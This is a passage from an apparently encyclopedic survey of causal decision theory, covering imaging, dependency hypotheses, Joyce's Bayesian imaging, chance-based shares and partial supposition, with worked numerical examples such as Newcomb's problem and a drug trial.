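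*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Joyce (1999), proves a theorem that starts from two basic notions, probability under a supposition and preference under a supposition. The theorem covers both evidential and causal decision theory, so the evidential theory no longer has a formal advantage. Because it covers both, it can't determine which kind of supposition we should use when we make a choice, or whether causal supposition is a form of imaging.

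Such theorems also have a general limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is confused about bets on a coin. He prefers bets as if he gave heads a probability of 60 percent, though his evidence leads him to give it 40 percent. If we define his probabilities by his preferences, maximizing expected utility requires only that his preferences be coherent.

Blackwell (2023) extends theories of this general kind to people with imprecise credences in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*. The paper also proves that one way of reading these people's preferences among acts directly from their current beliefs works only when general imaging can express the kind of supposition involved.

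### Lewis, Skyrms and dependency hypotheses

Lewis and Brian Skyrms found another way to avoid the problem with the coin, without using an image. Their formula is

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × u(A and K),

where each K is a dependency hypothesis and u(A and K) is the average utility of the worlds where A and K are both true, weighted by their probabilities conditional on A and K. For Lewis, a dependency hypothesis fully specifies how the things you care about depend on what you do now. For Skyrms, it specifies all the relevant factors outside your influence.

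A dependency hypothesis can involve chances. In the coin bet, the hypothesis might be that heads would have a chance of 1/2 if you took the bet, which again gives a value of −$99.50. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the million is there and that it isn't. Each has a probability of 1/2, so one-boxing has a value of $500,000 and two-boxing has a value of $501,000, just as with imaging.

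We can't use just any set of alternatives in place of the Ks. If we divided the possibilities in Newcomb's problem into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the formula would give $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Joyce called this problem partition dependence and thought it made causal decision theory hard to apply to real decisions. His own formula avoids it by using the probability of each alternative on the supposition that the act is performed. On the supposition that you take one box, the prediction is right only if the million is inside, so "right" has a probability of 0.5 and the value is $500,000 again.

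The three formulas differ in how much they assume about what would happen if you did something else.

| Theory | Expected utility of A | What must be definite at each world |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker; Gibbard and Harper | Σ_O P(if A were done, O would result) × u(O) | The outcome that A would have |
| Lewis; Skyrms | Σ_K P(K) × u(A and K) | The chances that outcomes would have if you did A |
| Sobel; Joyce | Σ_w P_A(w) × u(w) | The shares that go to the closest A-worlds |

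Gallow sets out when they agree. The first two agree if every act has a definite outcome at every world, the outcomes cover everything you care about, and each K specifies the outcome that each act would have. The second and third agree if there are always definite chances that would obtain if you did A, the shares equal those chances, and your credences given A and K match them too. The last condition might fail if you had a crystal ball that told you how a coin would land.

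The second and third formulas agree because they average the same utilities with the same weights. The same chances hold at every world where a hypothesis K is true, so imaging on A divides each of these worlds' probability in the same way. None of that probability leaves K, because K is outside your influence, so P_A(K) = P(K). Within K, imaging gives each world a share of that probability equal to the world's chance if you did A, which is also your credence in the world given A and K.

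Joyce doubted that the chances are always definite. He thought, for example, that nothing about the actual world settles how likely it is that your next child would become a dentist if you had one more child than you ever will. Lewis also had misgivings about assuming that the chances are always definite, and conceded that if the assumption failed, people might have to choose between his theory and Sobel's.

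The theories can also differ for another reason. Lewis's formula uses credences conditional on A and K, so it gives no answer if "A and K" has a probability of 0. *The Faulty Signal Problem* argues that this happens in a wider class of decisions than Wlodek Rabinowicz had recognized, especially where counterfactuals are asymmetric. An example with three worlds shows how an asymmetry can cause it. In the first world you go left, and if you had gone right, the second world would have resulted. In the second world you go right, but if you had gone left, the third world would have resulted, not the first. The hypothesis "left leads to the first world and right leads to the second" is then true only in the first world, where you go left. Lewis's formula needs the value of going right given that hypothesis, which is undefined because you never go right when the hypothesis is true. Imaging on going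 right still gives an answer, because it moves the first world's probability to the second.

Lewis answered such worries by saying that a rational person would never give "A and K" a probability of exactly 0, and that the formula works with any positive probability, however small. This helps only if there is some possible world, perhaps a very strange one, where you go right and the hypothesis is still true. The three-world example has no such world. *The Faulty Signal Problem* also raises the deeper objection that by conditionalizing on the act, Lewis still treats a deliberating agent as someone who produces evidence. It concludes that a genuinely causal decision theory needs imaging.

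## How a world's probability should be divided among the closest worlds

General imaging lets us divide a world's probability among the closest A-worlds, but it doesn't specify how. When we supposed that you had tossed the coin last night, we took the 0.6 from the world where you didn't toss it and split it equally between heads and tails. Other divisions are possible, and the choice among them can determine whether an act was worth doing.

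Suppose you had agreed beforehand to pay $30 if you tossed the coin and to receive $100 if it landed heads. With equal shares, heads has a probability of 0.4, so tossing was worth 0.4 × $100 − $30 = $10. If we instead divide the 0.6 in proportion to the credences that heads and tails already have, heads has a probability of 0.25, so tossing was worth −$5. Not tossing was worth nothing, so you should have tossed the coin under equal shares but not under proportional ones.

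### Joyce's change of mind

James Joyce has defended both. In 1999 he adopted Gärdenfors's rule and suggested dividing a world's probability equally among the closest worlds. He later called this Laplacian imaging because it relies on a kind of principle of indifference. He argued that the shares reflect your judgments about how similar worlds are, and that these judgments don't depend on how likely you think the worlds are. Your credences determine only how much probability there is to move from each world.

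"I wish I had those lines back", Joyce wrote in *Causal reasoning and backtracking*. He had come to think that when several worlds tie for closest, you still have good reason to treat them differently. You began by thinking some of them more likely than others, and your evidence hasn't changed. His new rule, Bayesian imaging, therefore gives each of the closest A-worlds v the share

T_A(w, v) = P(v) / P(the closest A-worlds to w).

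An obvious defect of equal shares is that they depend on how we count worlds. If we include a world where the coin lands on its edge, that world gets a third of the probability. If we split heads into two worlds according to which way the head faces, heads gets two thirds. Bayesian imaging avoids both results because an unlikely world gets a small share, and splitting a world only divides its share between the new worlds.

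In the coin example, though, Bayesian imaging seems to give the worse answer, because your faint memory of tails counts even if you didn't toss the coin.

The result is even worse if you find the coin lying tails up. Your credence that you tossed it and got heads is then 0, so heads gets no share, and you must be certain that the coin would have landed tails if you had tossed it. And if you are certain that you didn't toss it, the formula divides by zero, so Bayesian imaging loses one of imaging's main advantages over conditionalization.

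### Conditionalizing within cells

Bayesian imaging takes a simple form when closeness sorts the worlds into cells, so that the closest A-worlds to any world where A is false are all the A-worlds in its cell. Take a cell x in which A has some probability, and an A-world v in that cell. This world keeps its own probability and gets its share of what the cell's other worlds give up:

P_A(v) = P(v) + P(not-A and x) × P(v) / P(A and x)
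= P(x) × P(v) / P(A and x)
= P(x) × P(v|A and x).

Adding up the worlds where C is true gives

P_A(C) = Σ_x P(x) × P(C|A and x).

We conditionalize on A within each cell but leave the cells' probabilities unchanged. If all the A-worlds tie for closest to every world where A is false, there is just one cell and the formula reduces to P(C|A). That is why Bayesian imaging and conditionalization both gave heads 0.25.

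With more cells, the formula has the same form as Skyrms's, where each cell is a hypothesis about factors outside your influence. It also has the same form as a rule that the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls adjustment for direct causes. Pearl draws causal relations as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To find out what would happen if we set a variable to some value, we take the probability of each outcome given that value and each possible state of the variable's direct causes, then average over those states using their prior probabilities. Joyce shows that Bayesian imaging agrees with Pearl's rule if the graph includes the relevant common causes and we treat worlds as equally close when they agree about everything that isn't an effect of A.

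Joyce has an example in which a drug affects age groups differently.

| Age | Share of patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 35% | 25% | 67% |
| 25 to 65 | 40% | 83% | 50% |
| Over 65 | 25% | 40% | 40% |

We can work out three different estimates from Joyce's figures of how likely a patient would be to recover with the drug and without it, depending on which patients we put in the same cell.

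| Cells | Chance of recovery with the drug | Chance of recovery without it |
|---|---|---|
| All patients together | 56.7% | 52.5% |
| Over 65, and everyone else | 55% | 55% |
| Three age groups | 52.1% | 53.3% |

The drug looks helpful when we put all the patients together, partly because the middle group recovers more often and makes up half of those who took the drug but only 40 percent of all patients. If we divide them into two cells, the drug seems to do nothing, and with three it seems slightly harmful on average. Joyce says the right choice depends on whether the difference between youth and middle age really affects how the drug works, which we can't determine from probabilities alone.

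Imaging can also help where there is no common cause to adjust for. Joyce imagines a dean who hires philosophers for being funny or good-looking. Among those hired, good looks are evidence against a sense of humor, because anyone who lacks one quality must have the other, even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause. To work out how a new lecturer's looks would affect his teaching evaluations, we can put the worlds where he is funny in one cell and the worlds where he is not in another. Imaging on his being handsome then leaves the probability that he is funny unchanged.

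### What happens to Gärdenfors's theorem

Bayesian imaging isn't linear, because its shares depend on P. Joyce remarks that Gärdenfors's proof has a hidden assumption, which is that the shares are fixed, but this isn't a mistake in the theorem. The assumption is hidden only if we use the name "general imaging" for every rule that moves probability to the closest worlds, including Joyce's own. Joyce gives up the idea that a good rule for causal supposition has to be linear.

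With fixed shares, the image averages how likely C would be at each world w if A were true. With Bayesian imaging, how likely C would be at w also depends on how likely you think other worlds are. But if w is actual, those other worlds are not, and it is hard to see why your credence in them should matter. It might matter if it reflected some fact about w, such as the chances there, but then we could use the chances themselves.

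### Shares from chances

On this third view, heads gets half of the untossed world's probability because the coin would have had a 1/2 chance of landing heads if tossed, not because there are two closest worlds. If you knew that the coin was bent and had a 90 percent chance of landing heads, heads would end up with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, whereas equal shares would still give it 0.4.

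Sobel understood the shares in roughly this way, and Joyce came close to doing so in 1999. Because Joyce doubted that the chances are always definite, he set only limits, which Gallow reports:

expected chance of C if A ≤ P_A(C) ≤ 1 − expected chance of not-C if A.

Suppose you are 70 percent confident that heads would have a chance of 1/2 and 30 percent confident that it would have no definite chance. The expected chances of heads and tails are then each 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the image probability of heads must be between 0.35 and 0.65. If you are sure there is a definite chance, the two limits coincide.

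Gallow also describes a way to stay within the limits by combining chances with prior probabilities. Suppose you have two coins in your pocket, a fair one and a bent one with a 0.9 chance of landing heads, and nothing settles which you would have tossed. If you think you toss the fair coin three quarters of the time, you can use that prior for the choice of coin and the chances for how it lands. The probability of heads is then 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6.

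Chances change over time, so we need to say which time's chances we mean. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, defend the view that probabilities under a causal supposition should match expected conditional chances. They point out that in Newcomb's problem this view favors taking both boxes only if we use the chances just before you choose. Before the predictor acts, there is a high chance that the opaque box will be empty if you take both boxes and full if you take only that box, so those earlier chances would favor taking only the opaque box.

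Choosing a time is harder when the supposition has no exact date. Suppose a closely guarded prisoner had tried to escape at some point last week. Sunday's chances make it likely that he would have drugged the guards first, while Friday's chances rule out an attempt on Monday. Elstein and Williams suggest using a different time for each way the attempt could have happened.

Evidence about how a chance process turned out raises another problem. If we average the chances just before the toss over every world, including those where you did toss the coin, heads gets 0.5 and tossing was worth $20. This ignores your memory that the coin landed tails, which is relevant if you did toss it. Joyce's limits also give exactly 0.5 here, so they need an exception for people with such evidence.

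Schwarz gives the example of a cat that spent the night in one of two rooms and came out unharmed. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation was 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2. The expected chance that the cat would have survived in room 2 is therefore only 0.02, which seems far too low, since it may well have been in room 2. Schwarz thinks such cases are a problem for imaging too, but imaging can do better if worlds where the supposition is true keep their probability. If the cat was equally likely to enter either room, its survival makes room 2 twice as likely as room 1, so room 2 has probability 2/3. We leave that 2/3 where it is and use the chance only for the remaining 1/3, which gives 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.02, or about 0.67.

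This doesn't help with another of his examples, Morgenbesser's coin. A fair coin has landed heads, and you didn't bet on it. If you had bet on heads, you would have won, assuming that your bet wouldn't have affected the toss. Yet just before the toss, the chance of winning such a bet was 1/2. You know that you didn't bet, so no world where you bet has any probability to keep. To get the right answer, we have to count worlds where the coin still lands heads as closer, but that doesn't follow from the chances.

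### Is the analysis empty?

In Schwarz's view, the imaging analysis is "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe" until we say more about the shares. If every world gives v the share P(v|A), imaging becomes conditionalization. If every world gives v the share P(v), supposing A changes nothing. If each world's shares are its own conditional chances, we get the expected chance of C given A. In *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026) similarly object that imaging without restrictions can turn any probability function into any other, so a supposition about an effect could change the probability of its cause.

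Gärdenfors's version is somewhat less permissive. His theorem excludes shares equal to P(v|A) or P(v) because they depend on your credences, and shares equal to P(v) also fail to make A certain. But many choices remain, so heads could get any probability from 0.1 to 0.7.

A better reply is that imaging is a framework for comparing theories of supposition. J. Robert G. Williams worried that imaging might conflict with the view that probabilities under a supposition are expected conditional chances. Schwarz answers that it can't, because that view is itself one way of choosing the shares.

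But a framework can't explain why one choice is right. Williams (2010), in *Tenable conditionals*, wants to be able to say where someone went wrong if they have crazy probabilities under a supposition. Closeness could explain the mistake if we had an independent account of it, but Williams thinks many existing accounts give the wrong probabilities.

Elstein and Williams illustrate the problem with a game that the Devil offers you. If a fair coin lands heads on every one of a very large number of tosses, you go to hell, and otherwise you win a small prize. On Lewis's account of closeness, worlds with such remarkable coincidences are further away than worlds without them. If you are certain that you won't play, imaging gives going to hell a probability of zero, so playing comes out better however terrible hell is. If we use chances instead, going to hell keeps its tiny probability, and the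 game isn't worth playing if hell is bad enough.

A defender of imaging can drop Lewis's rule about coincidences and take the shares from chances, or she can follow Joyce and define closeness as agreement about everything that isn't an effect of A. Either way, the explanation now relies on chance or causation instead of similarity. This is a serious loss for anyone who hoped to explain causal supposition by similarity alone. It matters less to Joyce, who wanted a rule that people could use whatever they think causation is. We also still lack a complete account of how ordinary facts determine what is likely under a supposition.

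### Making A more probable but not certain

So far we have supposed that A is certainly true. But you may decide to play football on Sunday while knowing that rain or illness could stop you. To evaluate such a decision, we might want to suppose that A has some probability r below 1.

Richard Jeffrey extended conditionalization to cover such cases. His rule averages the probabilities conditional on A and on not-A, with weights r and 1 − r. The obvious counterpart is Jeffrey imaging:

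P*(C) = r × P_A(C) + (1 − r) × P_not-A(C).

In *The Logic of Partial Supposition*, Eva and Hartmann object that this rule violates a monotonicity condition. If A entails B, then supposing A to be more probable shouldn't make B less probable. For example, deciding to play football shouldn't make it less likely that you will play football or basketball.

Their example has four worlds, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.4. Suppose A is true only at the first world, and its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.35. The second and fourth worlds tie for closest to the first.

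| World | Original probability | After Bayesian imaging on not-A | After Jeffrey imaging to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.0845 |
| Third | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.143 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4225 |

Let B be true everywhere except at the fourth world. A entails B, but the probability of B falls from 0.6 to 0.5775. This happens because the formula first moves all of A's probability elsewhere, mostly to the fourth world, and then doesn't put enough of it back. Even if we left A's probability at 0.3, the fourth world's would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455.

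This example uses Joyce's 2010 rule, which Eva and Hartmann had thought in an earlier paper would lessen the difficulty. They prove that sharp imaging and general imaging with fixed shares also violate the condition.

Melissa Fusco answered in 2023 with a form of partial imaging that does satisfy monotonicity. Fusco treats conditionalization as a kind of imaging and, like Joyce, gives up linearity. In *On the dilemma for partial subjunctive supposition* (2024), Zhang instead partly defends Jeffrey imaging by showing that it satisfies a modified monotonicity condition. Zhang traces the conflict to two other requirements and shows that only Jeffrey's original rule can meet both.

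Gebharter and colleagues start from a causal graph. In their example, a fire makes a fire alarm more likely to go off, and the alarm makes people leave the building. To suppose that the alarm has a 0.8 probability of going off, we delete the arrow from the fire to the alarm, set the alarm's probability to 0.8, and recalculate the other probabilities. The probability of an evacuation rises from 0.16 to 0.786, while the probability of a fire stays at 0.005. Under Jeffrey's original rule, the probability of a fire would rise to 0.025, because the alarm is evidence of a fire.

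They then express this as imaging by having every world give v a share of its probability equal to v's probability after the change. This gives the right totals, but a world with a fire sends almost all of its probability to worlds without one. The causal graph alone determines the shares, regardless of closeness.

This rule also violates Eva and Hartmann's monotonicity condition. "The alarm goes off" entails "the alarm goes off or there is no fire", which is false only if there is a fire and no alarm. The probability of a fire and no alarm is initially 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001. Once we delete the arrow, fires no longer set off the alarm, so this probability rises to 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. Supposing that the alarm is more likely to go off therefore makes a logical consequence of its going off slightly less likely. We should expect this if something other than fire now controls the alarm, so the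 condition may be too strong for causal supposition.
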